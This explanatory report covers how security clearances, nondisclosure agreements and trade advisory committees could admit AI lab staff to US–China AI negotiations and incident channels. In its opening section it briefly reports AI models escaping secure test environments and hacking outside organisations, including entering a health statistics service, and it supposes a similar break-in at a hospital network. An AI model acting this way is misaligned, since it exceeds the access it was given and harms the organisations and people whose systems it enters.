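# Security clearances and confidentiality duties for company staff on government delegations

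## Why governments might need company engineers in closed talks

Governments negotiate agreements about technologies that private companies build, and later argue over whether each side is complying. Officials sometimes need help from people with first-hand knowledge of the technology, who usually work for a company with a stake in the result. Security clearances and confidentiality duties are the main legal tools for admitting these people to closed talks. A clearance is an official finding that a person or company may have access to secret government information. A confidentiality duty is a legal obligation, usually set out in a signed agreement, not to disclose what one learns. Defence contractors have worked under both for decades.

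The difficulty is unusually great with large AI models because the evidence about what a model can do, how it was trained and what it did on a given day is in the test records and logs of the few competing companies that develop the most capable models. Governments learn much of it only when a company chooses to tell them. Safety testing in the United States is voluntary. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes an opt-in framework under a June 2026 order from President Trump, and says some of its benchmarks would stay confidential. In the weeks before that August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that a handful of their models had got out of secure test environments and hacked outside organisations.

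In another case, OpenAI reported that one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that individual records were opened. Australian officials can read their own server logs, but OpenAI holds the record of the model's task and what it did before and after.

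Australia is an American ally. Suppose instead that a model from an American lab broke into a Chinese hospital network during a training run, and Beijing asked Washington whether this was an attack. To answer truthfully, Washington would need to know what instructions the model had, whether a person was steering it, whether copies were still running and whether it could happen again. An engineer at the lab might answer most of these questions in an afternoon, but a diplomat could not, and might not know which of the lab's answers to doubt. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice or how to respond, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

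### Compliance commissions and their privacy rule

Governments that have signed an agreement often set up a compliance commission, a standing body in which they discuss in private whether each is keeping the agreement. The best-known example is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union established in December 1972 under that year's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and staff, and the two sides met at least twice a year, normally in Geneva. Under Article XIII, they considered compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Either side could also volunteer information to reassure the other. The commission could not convict or punish anyone, and a session might end in an explanation, an agreed procedure or disagreement.

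Under paragraph 8 of the regulations that the two governments adopted on 30 May 1973, the Standing Consultative Commission's proceedings "shall be conducted in private," and the commission "may not make its proceedings public except with the express consent of both Commissioners." Either commissioner could therefore block their publication. But the rule covered only the proceedings, so each government could still publish its own opinion of the other's conduct, as the Reagan administration did at length in the 1980s.

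A dispute from the 1970s shows the kind of question that came up. The treaty barred both sides from testing air-defence equipment as a defence against ballistic missiles. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence picked up signals suggesting that a radar from the Soviet SA-5 air-defence system had tracked ballistic missiles in flight. The United States raised the matter in the commission in early 1975. The Soviet side denied any forbidden test and pointed out that the treaty allowed the use of such radars for range safety and instrumentation. The State Department told Congress in 1978 that the activity had stopped soon after the United States raised it. To judge the Soviet answer, somebody had to be able to tell a radar being used for range safety from one being used to practise an interception.

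Because the talks were private, the United States could press its point without publishing how it had collected the signals, and the Soviet Union could change its behaviour without admitting to anything. Privacy did not always help. The United States raised the issue of a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but the Soviet government admitted only in 1989, after years of public accusation, that the radar broke the treaty.

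The rule would be awkward for a company engineer. If an AI agreement had a similar commission, and the parties were arguing over whether a training run had exceeded a limit, an engineer in the room could not tell a manager what the other side had said, even about the manager's own product. The rule also binds governments and their commissioners, but each government has to bind everyone else it brings under its own law, using clearances and signed promises.

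### Where the US–China talks stand

No commission of this kind exists for AI, and the United States and China have no detailed AI agreement for one to examine. They do have a dialogue, which came out of the meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), argues that the dialogue should stay modest, with technical experts in government agencies regularly exchanging testing methods and safety practices but not bargaining. If it did, there would be little to verify for some time.

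In early September, Reuters reported, citing one anonymous source, that the United States had floated a proposal to ask American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and to share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Deccan Chronicle carried the story as *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The proposal would make company staff participants in the arrangement, whereas so far they have at most been sources of information for it. Chinese staff would be subject to Beijing's own rules on what they may disclose. The evidence for the proposal is thin. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results from the September summit, does not mention self-policing, and neither do American press accounts of the White House fact sheet.

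US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met for the talks in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent told reporters on 20 September that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their existing economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The link to trade consultations matters for staffing because US trade officials already have a standing system of company advisers.

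At the summit a few days later, the two governments agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue, with another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". If the administration holds to that position, it will not set up a compliance commission quickly.

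In a November speech before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described a dialogue in which the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November, after the summit, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, has the fullest version of his remarks and puts the next Trump–Xi meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans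 in charge of military AI*. If either government wanted to check compliance, it would face the engineering question of what record a weapons system would leave to prove that a person made the decision.

### Who is in the room

The lead negotiators are publicly known. Bessent leads for the United States, and a senior official told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, are "the point guys on China". He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York. Curi and Caputo also reported that the ministers' talks there might be followed by working-level meetings, where one would expect to find technical people. Neither government has published a list of who attended. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the participants were not yet settled. In early September, a White House official told Reuters that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting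 in mid-September", about two weeks before one took place.

EconoTimes wrote on 17 November that public materials did not specify who would staff the incident channel, what would count as reportable or what either side should do after an alert. The later accounts of Shenzhen do not include these details either. The published record therefore does not show a lab employee on either country's negotiating team, though it does not rule out that labs advised a team privately.

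The US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 shows that the choice of delegates matters. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the talks' drift into political and trade complaints. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side. In 2026 the lead passed to the Treasury and the trade office, which are not technical agencies and will have to get engineering expertise from elsewhere.

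The dispute is over where a delegation's technical experts should come from. MacCarthy and Schonander want "qualified technical experts from key government agencies". They also quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks senior political figures are useful only if each delegation also includes people who know AI, cyber operations and intelligence well and have "lab-level expertise". That phrase could mean current or former lab employees, or officials who know as much as they do. Much of the disagreement about company engineers is about whether there are enough such officials.

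Executives often appear around diplomatic talks, so they are easy to mistake for negotiators. The White House named 16 business leaders who would travel with Trump to Beijing in May 2026, and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, boarded the plane at a refuelling stop in Alaska, according to Fudan University. *AI titans to attend Xi White House dinner* (Gold, 2026) confirmed before the September state dinner that OpenAI's Sam Altman would be a guest. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council the day before the dinner, and that Amodei called for systems that would let governments verify each other's AI commitments.

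None of this made them part of a negotiating team. A dinner guest may lobby both presidents, but does not speak for a state, sees no negotiating instructions and has no special duty of confidentiality. The same is true of the scholars and other experts in "Track Two" talks, the unofficial meetings at think tanks and universities that NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes. The legal problem starts when a government shares its secrets with an outsider or lets the outsider hear the other government's secrets.

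### The legal terms

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its release would harm national security. In the United States, access depends on two separate official findings. A personnel clearance is a finding that a named person may receive classified information up to a set level. A facility clearance, which the regulation calls an entity eligibility determination, is a finding that a company, as a legal entity, may have access to classified information. It concerns the company and its owners at least as much as its buildings.

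A person with a security clearance may see only the information that a particular task requires, a rule known as need to know. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who is helping to assess one incident therefore has no right to read the negotiators' fallback positions. Anyone who gets access to US classified information also signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, promising not to reveal it. The duties under that agreement continue after the job ends.

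US law also classifies outside advisers by whom they speak for. A representative member is appointed by the government to speak for an outside interest, such as an industry. The advice is understood to be partisan, and the federal conflict-of-interest laws for employees do not apply. A special government employee is a temporary employee who is expected to serve no more than 130 days a year and owes the government independent judgment. Most of those conflict-of-interest laws do apply to special government employees, so an engineer in that role could face criminal charges for giving advice that a representative member could lawfully give.

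Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code bars federal employees, regular or special, from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter if they know it will affect their own financial interests. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or a company with which the employee is discussing a job count as the employee's own. Giving advice counts as taking part. A "particular matter" focuses on specific parties or an identifiable class of them, so limits on the handful of companies that train the largest models probably qualify, but a general debate about technology policy does not. Agencies can grant written waivers, for instance when an official finds the interest too small to affect the person's work.

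### Three separate risks

Objections to company staff in closed talks tend to run together three worries that call for different remedies.

An engineer might leak classified information to a foreign government or the press. Clearances, backed by criminal law, exist mainly to prevent this.

An engineer can bring information back to their employer without passing on a document. Someone who learns in a closed session how a rival lab tests its models, or which limits the government would accept, can use that knowledge at work, for example by advising against a project that the coming rules will make worthless. The information may be unclassified, and the engineer may be entirely loyal to the country.

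A company expert can give slanted advice without disclosing anything. For example, the expert might tell the delegation that an inspection is impractical when it is the one that would cost the expert's employer most. The expert may well believe this after years in a company where everyone does. A promise of secrecy does not prevent slanted advice and, if anything, makes the problem worse, because outsiders who could have corrected the advice never hear it.

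Governments have four broad ways to respond. They can clear the company and its staff, as they do with defence contractors, and then share whatever the task requires. They can consult cleared advisers at home, who keep their company jobs and advise in confidence but do not meet the other side. They can formally name company experts as members of the delegation, known as accredited delegates, so that an engineer is there to answer technical claims. Or they can keep company employees off the delegation and rely on their own technical staff.

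## The case for clearing the company and its staff

The US government routinely shares classified information with private companies through the National Industrial Security Program, which dates from an executive order of January 1993. The detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), cover every executive agency and every company, university or other private body that receives classified information from one. Anyone who wants the government to treat AI labs as it treats defence contractors can point out that this system already exists and that officials know how to run it. The law also settles some awkward disputes. For instance, a contractor has to report unfavourable information about its own cleared staff, and under Becker v. Philco, a 1967 federal appeals case, an employee generally cannot win a defamation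 suit over a report that the rules required.

The system could also serve the departments now running the China talks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), five agencies oversee security at private companies: the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Treasury is not one of them, so it would need an agreement with the Defense Department before it released classified information to a lab. The Defense Department would then check the lab's security.

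Clearing company staff lets officials speak candidly with them. In the hospital example, American intelligence might hold intercepted traffic that shows what the model did inside the Chinese network. Officials could question an uncleared engineer about the model, but they could not show the engineer the traffic or explain why one odd entry in it worried them. The engineer might then answer their questions correctly without addressing that worry.

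Clearing the company also lets the government impose security duties on the employer, whereas a signed promise binds only the engineer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures*, a cleared company must run a programme to detect insider threats, inspect its own security at least once a year and accept government reviews, some of them unannounced. Its most senior manager certifies to the government each year that the company has done the inspection and corrected any problems it found. If someone reports a security violation involving classified information, the company must start an inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms a loss, the company's final report must name the person mainly responsible and state any disciplinary action.

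A company that fails in these duties can lose its clearance. The government can also "invalidate" the clearance, which in effect suspends it and stops the company from bidding for new classified contracts. That threat matters a great deal to a shipbuilder but would matter less to a lab that earns nearly all its money from consumers and ordinary businesses.

### Who is asking for it

Two leading labs asked for faster clearances in March 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting proposals for an AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) urged the administration to "expedite security clearances for industry professionals" and to set up classified channels between the labs and the intelligence agencies. It listed both among measures to stop foreign powers stealing models. A week later Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, asked for faster facility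 clearances and said they can take a year or longer. OpenAI wanted them so that labs could work with the national security agencies on pilot projects and custom models, including models trained on classified data. It also wanted the government to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies.

Anthropic asked for clearances because it wanted help against spies. OpenAI made its request under the heading of government adoption of AI, which would bring it customers. Neither company asked for clearances so that its staff could advise negotiators, so the submissions show that the companies are willing to enter the clearance system but are weak evidence that the system suits a treaty delegation.

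Some of the pressure for clearances has come from government. In December 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the National Security Agency was considering rules for AI work on cryptography that could require clearances and give the agency a first look at findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. Outside government, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of the leading labs as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to the companies as a business decision.

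If the cryptography rules went ahead, some lab researchers would get clearances for reasons unrelated to diplomacy. This could also help a delegation, because agencies normally accept each other's clearance decisions without repeating the investigation. The researchers' access to classified information would still depend on their need to know.

### Clearing the company, step by step

Suppose the Treasury wanted a lab to help judge, from classified evidence, whether another country's training run had exceeded an agreed limit. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (Code of Federal Regulations, title 32, section 117.9) sets out the procedure for clearing the lab.

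The lab cannot apply for a clearance on its own. It needs a sponsor, either a government contracting office or a company that already has a clearance, and the government must have a legitimate need for the lab to see classified information. This prevents companies from collecting clearances as evidence of quality, and a cleared company may not use its status in advertising. The sponsoring office is normally the part of a department that handles purchasing, so the negotiators would have to work through it, though they would not necessarily have to buy anything. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the "contracts or agreements" that can justify a clearance include memoranda of understanding, and the need can also be a foreign government's.

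The lab itself must exist under the laws of a US state, the District of Columbia, a US territory or a recognised tribe, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity in its business dealings. A British or French lab could not qualify directly, but its American subsidiary might, subject to the rules on foreign owners.

Three posts at the lab then require cleared people. The senior management official is in charge of the facility and may not delegate personal accountability for it. The facility security officer directs the protection of classified information day to day, and a third official runs the insider-threat programme. One employee may hold the last two posts, which helps a small firm. Everyone in these posts needs a clearance at the same level as the company's, so a lab that wants to receive Top Secret information needs a senior management official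 who can pass a Top Secret investigation.

Other powerful people at the lab do not always need clearances. The company must list anyone who holds a majority interest or who can influence its management or its classified work. The government may require these people to be cleared or let the board exclude them. To exclude someone, the board resolves that the person will not have access to classified information and is not in a position to harm the company's classified work. This could help a lab with an influential founder who is not a US citizen, as long as the founder does not run the company.

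Once the application is in, the government may grant an interim clearance while it finishes the investigations. It can process the company and the engineers whose help it wants at the same time, but the engineers can't see anything classified until both they and the company have clearances. The government approves storage of classified information separately from access to it, so it could let lab staff read evidence in a Treasury building without ever approving a safe at the lab.

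A facility clearance has no fixed end date, but the government may end it when the company no longer needs access. This is sensible for ordinary contracts but inconvenient for an incident channel, because nobody knows in advance which lab's model will cause the next incident. A standing agreement with each major lab to advise on incidents would probably establish a continuing need for access, though an official would have to be willing to defend that interpretation.

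### Limiting foreign influence

A company can meet every other condition for clearance and still fail because of who has power over it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a US company is subject to FOCI when a foreign interest has the power, even if never used, to direct its affairs in a way that might expose classified information or damage classified work. A foreign interest can be a foreign government, a company organised abroad or any person who is not a US citizen or national.

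The company declares its foreign ties on Standard Form 328. Officials then weigh the size and source of any foreign stake, along with factors such as the foreign country's record of spying on American targets. If they find foreign influence of this kind, the company is ineligible for a clearance until it puts an acceptable remedy in place. A company that already has a clearance may keep it while it negotiates a remedy in good faith, as long as there is no sign that classified information is in danger.

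The remedies for foreign ownership get stricter as the owner's power grows.

| Remedy | Foreign owner's position | What changes | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Cannot elect or appoint a director | The board names the shareholder and certifies each year that the shareholder has no access to classified information | No added limit |
| Security control agreement | Has a right to a board seat but not control | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director | No added limit |
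| Special security agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | The owner keeps a voice on the board but cannot have a majority | Extra approval usually needed for Top Secret and other specially protected information |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Effectively owns or controls the company | Cleared US citizens take over the owner's votes and join the board | No added limit |

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles this work for the Pentagon. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives an example of when a board resolution is suitable: a British national owns 10 percent of a company's voting stock but cannot use it to appoint a director. A lab with a few passive foreign shareholders might need only a board resolution.

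A special security agreement is harder to fit to treaty work. It lets the foreign owner take part in managing the business, so the government is more careful about what the company sees. Before the company receives Top Secret information or intelligence from especially sensitive sources, officials must usually find that its access is consistent with the national interest. When the information belongs to another agency, that agency must also agree. It has 30 days from receiving the request to answer, and can ask for more information during that time. Evidence that a foreign state is breaking a treaty will often be Top Secret or come from these sensitive sources.

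A proxy agreement avoids the extra approval by removing the foreign owner from management almost entirely. The proxy holders must be US citizens who live in the country and have no earlier connection to the company or the owner. They cast the owner's votes as they see fit. The owner still benefits financially, and the agreement may let it veto drastic steps such as a merger or the sale of the business. An investor that bought into a lab to influence it would lose most of that influence.

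Foreign influence can also come from a loan or a large customer. The company may then have to renegotiate the loan, find other sources of income or separate the unit that does classified work from the rest. If the government has accepted an ownership remedy other than a board resolution, the company also needs a technology control plan. The plan sets out how the company will keep employees and visitors who are not US citizens away from information they are not authorised to see, with measures such as separate work areas, distinctive badges and escorts.

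### Clearing one engineer

If the delegation wants to consult a lab engineer who tests models before release, most of the procedure for clearing the engineer is in section 117.10 of the operating manual.

The lab starts the clearance process. It must decide that an engineer's access is essential to the classified work and request clearances for as few people as possible. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids using requests "to establish a cache of cleared employees," so the lab may not put forty engineers through the process in case one of them knows about some future incident. The rule limits how many people hold secrets, as intended, but it also leaves a delegation with fewer people to call on at short notice.

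The engineer shows proof of citizenship, such as a passport or naturalisation certificate, gives fingerprints and fills in the Questionnaire for National Security Positions, Standard Form 86. The lab's security officer or another designated employee checks that the answers are complete. That reviewer may not share them with anyone else at the lab or use them for another purpose, so the engineer's manager should not learn about, say, an old debt from the form.

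Investigators then check records and conduct interviews if necessary. The investigation is more demanding for Top Secret access than for Secret, and some agencies may add a polygraph test. This stage may be speeding up. In June 2026 DCSA said that AI was taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official described software that makes very small decisions and passes the result up to a person. Faster background checks would not shorten the time a lab spends finding a sponsor or settling the terms of a foreign-ownership remedy.

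The government makes the final decision, using guidelines that apply across its agencies, and the engineer's access must be "clearly consistent" with national security. If nothing adverse has turned up, officials can grant temporary eligibility, normally for no more than a year, before the investigation is complete. The lab may give the engineer classified information only after the engineer has signed the nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, in front of a witness and had a security briefing. Access to intelligence from especially sensitive sources needs a further decision by the agency responsible for it.

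Automated checks against official records continue while the clearance lasts. This continuous vetting can reveal an arrest or a financial collapse before the next full investigation. The lab must report adverse information about the engineer, though not rumour, and must still do so if the engineer leaves.

Cleared staff also have to report some of their personal activities, including foreign travel. A 2020 rule extended SEAD 3, a government-wide reporting directive, to all cleared contractor staff (Federal Register, 2020). Contractors under the Defense Department had until August 2022 to begin reporting foreign travel. The requirement would noticeably affect an AI researcher who attends conferences in several countries a year.

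The rules on suspicious contacts are hard to apply to negotiations. A company must report any effort, by a person of any nationality, to draw information out of a cleared employee, as well as any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service is interested in the employee. Drawing out information is part of the other delegation's job, so the rule, read literally, would make almost every session reportable. A government that seated a cleared engineer opposite Chinese officials would need to say beforehand which contacts it considered ordinary diplomacy and which it wanted reported, such as a dinner invitation from a delegate with an unusual interest in the engineer's finances.

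### Engineers who are not US citizens

Only US citizens can get an ordinary clearance. Others can get a limited access authorisation, but the government grants these only in rare cases. The person must have unusual skills urgently needed for a specific US government contract or agreement, and there must be no readily available citizen who has a clearance or could get one. A senior official at the agency that wants the help must approve.

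Even then, the authorisation covers nothing above Secret. The holder may not see intelligence, or anything that officials have not cleared for release to the holder's own country. The Code of Federal Regulations also excludes information that another government has classified or provided in confidence, which would seem to cover much of what the other side says in a closed session. A Canadian engineer who designed the model under discussion could therefore hold an authorisation and still be unable to read the intelligence behind an American accusation or the foreign reply. The authorisation is close to useless for most treaty work, except where a delegation can ask a purely technical question separately.

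Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that labs can protect national security and keep recruiting the world's best researchers if they vet foreign staff according to risk. That may be a sensible way to decide who can work on a model, but it does not entitle anyone to classified information. A lab that adopted it would still have to leave some of its best-informed people out of a classified briefing.

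### Two narrower routes

A full facility clearance is designed for companies that expect repeated classified work, but a treaty body may want help with only one dispute. For such cases, the manual provides a limited entity eligibility determination, which covers "a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement, or circumstance" and only the requesting agency's classified information. "Circumstance" is broad enough that it could plausibly mean one incident, or one question about whether a data centre has been used for a forbidden training run.

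The requesting agency has to describe a compelling need, explain why it wants limited access and formally accept the risk. The responsible security agency then records what the company may see and confirms the clearance only to the requesting agency. Access ends when it is no longer needed. A limited clearance suits a treaty body well because a lab that helped with one compliance question would gain no general right to government secrets and could not use the clearance to bid for other contracts.

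A lab that takes the limited route must still meet the other requirements, including the cleared managers and the American legal base, and the security agency does not have to offer the route. A separate limited determination exists for companies that cannot or will not fix a foreign-influence problem, but officials reserve it for exceptional cases. It is not available for Top Secret or other specially protected information if a foreign government owns or controls the company. The limited determination thus narrows what a lab can see far more than it reduces the work of getting cleared. Whether it would be any faster depends on how quickly the security agency acts.

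The other route is the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program. The Department of Homeland Security uses it to share classified cybersecurity information with employees of companies that own or run systems the country depends on, such as banks and power plants. The company has less paperwork because the department takes on many of the duties that would otherwise fall to the company's security officer. Even a company under foreign influence can join if the other security agencies accept the safeguards and the information can be released to the foreign country concerned.

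The programme seems well suited to an alert about a model that has broken into someone's network. Homeland Security could brief a few lab employees on the classified details and ask what they recognise. The lab would first have to count as an owner or operator of critical infrastructure, which is arguable for a company whose main product is a model. More awkwardly, the programme accepts only companies that do not need to store classified information, have no other agreement requiring access to it and do not already have a clearance. A lab that had followed OpenAI's 2025 advice and obtained a facility clearance for defence work would be ineligible.

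The programme is also limited to cybersecurity information, so participants could not use it to discuss a negotiating position or a disputed limit on training. As it stands, it could support part of an incident channel. It may be more useful as a model for a new programme, in which a government department takes on the security burden and the company supplies a few people with the relevant knowledge.

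### What a clearance tests

A government that wants only one engineer can also clear that person without clearing the company. The operating manual does not limit an agency's power to give classified access to an individual it chooses, and an agency clears its own consultants under its own procedures. This is simpler and avoids the foreign-ownership review of the company. But the government loses the main advantage of the contractor system, because the company would have no duty under the manual to report on the engineer, investigate a loss of classified information or admit inspectors.

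Investigators look for much the same things by either route. The headings in the older *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, include allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, personal conduct, financial considerations, alcohol and drugs. Newer guidelines have replaced them for current decisions, but the concerns are similar. Officials want to know whether the person is loyal and reliable, and whether a foreign government or a creditor could pressure them.

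Commercial rivalry can create a conflict of interest that the clearance procedure does not remove. An engineer with no debts, no foreign relatives and several million dollars in the employer's shares would seem a low financial risk, because the engineer would be hard to bribe. But the same shares give the engineer a strong reason to prefer a training limit that hurts a competitor. An agency may require a contractor's employee to fill in a financial disclosure form, which would reveal the shareholding, but nothing in the clearance procedure requires the engineer to sell the shares or stay out of a discussion that affects their value.

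The contractor system also gives the company some say over who inside it learns what. The government decides who is eligible, but the company initially judges which of its cleared employees have a need to know. The senior manager must "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations." This makes sense in a factory that makes missile parts, because someone has to answer for the whole site. The rule does not require the manager to read every paper, but a lab's chief executive could reasonably argue for being told which limits the engineer had been advising the government to accept.

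## The case for consulting cleared advisers at home

For half a century, US trade negotiators have consulted companies in confidence through individual advisers, without giving the companies security clearances. Each adviser personally promises to protect the government's information, keeps a company job and normally stays at home when the delegation travels. Because the employer has no clearance, its chief executive is not entitled to know what the adviser has read.

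Congress created this arrangement in section 135 of the Trade Act of 1974 to prepare for the Tokyo Round of multilateral trade talks. The statute, which appears in OpenJurist's *19 USC 2155*, requires the president to seek private-sector advice on negotiating objectives and bargaining positions, as far as possible before talks begin. The president must also set up committees for particular industries or subjects, and negotiators should keep them informed during the talks. The government may reject a committee's advice, but the US Trade Representative must tell the committee about any significant departure from it.

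The Commerce Department and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) jointly run the Industry Trade Advisory Committees. Their *Industry Trade Advisory Committees Operations Manual* (2018) says that advisers help officials identify foreign trade barriers, and that the United States can present "a united front" abroad because industry has already had its say at home. These claims come from the agencies that run the system, and the manual gives little evidence for them beyond mentioning the advisers' part in the Tokyo Round. The basic idea is still plausible, because a trade official may know that a foreign testing rule exists without knowing whether it delays an exporter by a week or shuts it out of the market.

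Congress also had a political use for the committees. When negotiators finish a trade agreement, each committee whose sector it affects must report to the president, Congress and USTR on whether the agreement "provides for equity and reciprocity within the sector". If negotiators had ignored the steel industry, for example, its committee could tell the legislators whose support the negotiators needed. This duty applies only to certain trade agreements, which might not include an AI agreement. But the committees can also advise on trade policy generally, which could plausibly cover an AI dialogue held under economic and trade consultations, as the New York talks were.

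### Who may join

The manual limits membership to US citizens who are not full-time government employees. Members may not be registered foreign agents, meaning people registered with the Justice Department because they do political or similar work for a foreign interest. Each member must represent a US entity that trades internationally, or an association or other organisation with an interest in trade. A company does not count as a US entity if foreigners control half its stock plus one share. If foreigners own 10 percent or more, the nominee must show that these owners do not control the company and will not affect the nominee's advice.

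This requirement is much lighter for an AI lab with several foreign investors than the ownership review for a facility clearance. The lab would have to persuade two agencies that its investors were harmless, but it would not have to change its board. The American subsidiary of a foreign-controlled lab would be worse off than under the contractor system, which might accept it under a proxy agreement, because it could not send a member at all.

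Advisers sit on the committees as representative members for a sponsor, usually their employer. The agencies choose them mainly for their ability to represent that sponsor. Under the manual, knowledge of the industry is only "a secondary consideration". USTR's *Notice of Continuation and Request for Applications* (2026) also lists an applicant's ability to contribute to the "America First Trade Policy" as a selection factor, although members are supposed to serve without regard to political affiliation.

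The government does not pay members or cover their travel, and a company can normally have only one seat on a committee. These terms probably favour executives and government-relations staff over engineers. For example, MarineLink's *Wing Group CEO Andrew Branagh Joins U.S. Department of Commerce Trade Advisory* (2026) reports that Branagh, president and chief executive of the Wing Group, joined the small-business committee in July 2026. A lab could sponsor the engineer who tests its models before release, but then it could not also send its policy director.

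### From a Secret clearance to a background check

In 2018 every member needed a Secret clearance from the Commerce Department. Clearances from other agencies did not count, so an engineer already cleared by the Pentagon would still have needed one from Commerce. The investigation could take several months, but Commerce could grant temporary access after a preliminary check. New members could then attend meetings once they had received a security briefing and signed a nondisclosure agreement. The duty of secrecy continued after the membership and clearance ended.

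As of June 2023, Commerce had rules telling cleared members of its advisory committees to sign Standard Form 312, take security training every year and report the same kinds of personal activity as cleared contractors do (Schnare, 2023, *Guidance on Clearance Holder Reporting and Training Requirements*).

The trade committees now have different conditions for membership. In March 2026, USTR invited applications for a four-year term and asked for "suitability for moderate risk public trust" and a signed nondisclosure agreement. A public trust finding follows a background check for sensitive but unclassified government work. It is not a security clearance and does not entitle anyone to classified information. The same conditions appear in the International Trade Administration's *ITAC 11 Charter*, which governs the steel committee and budgets $370.50 for each member's background check.

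The committees are still in force. Commerce filed a four-year charter for the steel committee on 16 July 2026. The March notice listed 15 industry committees, one more than in 2018. None is specifically about AI, but a lab would fit best on the digital economy committee. USTR's *Notice of Continuation and Request for Nominations* (2026) also announced the renewal of the senior Advisory Committee for Trade Policy and Negotiations.

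It is less clear how much of the manual still applies. Neither the March notice nor the steel charter mentions it. Its rules on representative members and closed meetings match the current charter, but its Secret clearance requirement does not. The manual also requires members to attend in person, whereas USTR now describes both in-person and virtual meetings, averaging about six a year. It is therefore best to use the manual as a guide to how the system handles confidential information and take the entry requirements from the 2026 documents.

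If an AI delegation copied the 2026 terms, it could show its advisers a confidential draft agreement, but not intelligence about a foreign training run unless they had clearances from somewhere else. Officials who wanted to share intelligence would have to restore the 2018 requirement.

Britain has also relied on nondisclosure agreements. In 2020, its Department for International Trade set up trade advisory groups for its post-Brexit negotiations, and the business representatives signed these agreements so that officials could discuss the talks with them. A government can arrange such agreements quickly, and they may be enough for a negotiation over tariffs. But unlike a security clearance, they don't involve an investigation into whether a foreign government or a creditor has leverage over the adviser.

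### Closed meetings and restricted papers

Federal advisory committees must normally announce their meetings and hold them in public, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains. Their members must also represent a balance of views. Section 135 keeps the balance requirement but lets the government close a trade committee's meeting and withhold its papers if disclosure would "seriously compromise" the development of trade policy or bargaining positions.

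Under the manual, a closed meeting includes the members, a federal officer who supervises the committee, a USTR representative and a few non-voting visitors from other committees. Other officials need a reason to attend. An outside expert may give a presentation but must then leave.

Members may not send alternates. This limits the number of people who know the government's plans, but it also prevents a lab from sending its specialist in computing hardware to one meeting and its specialist in model testing to the next.

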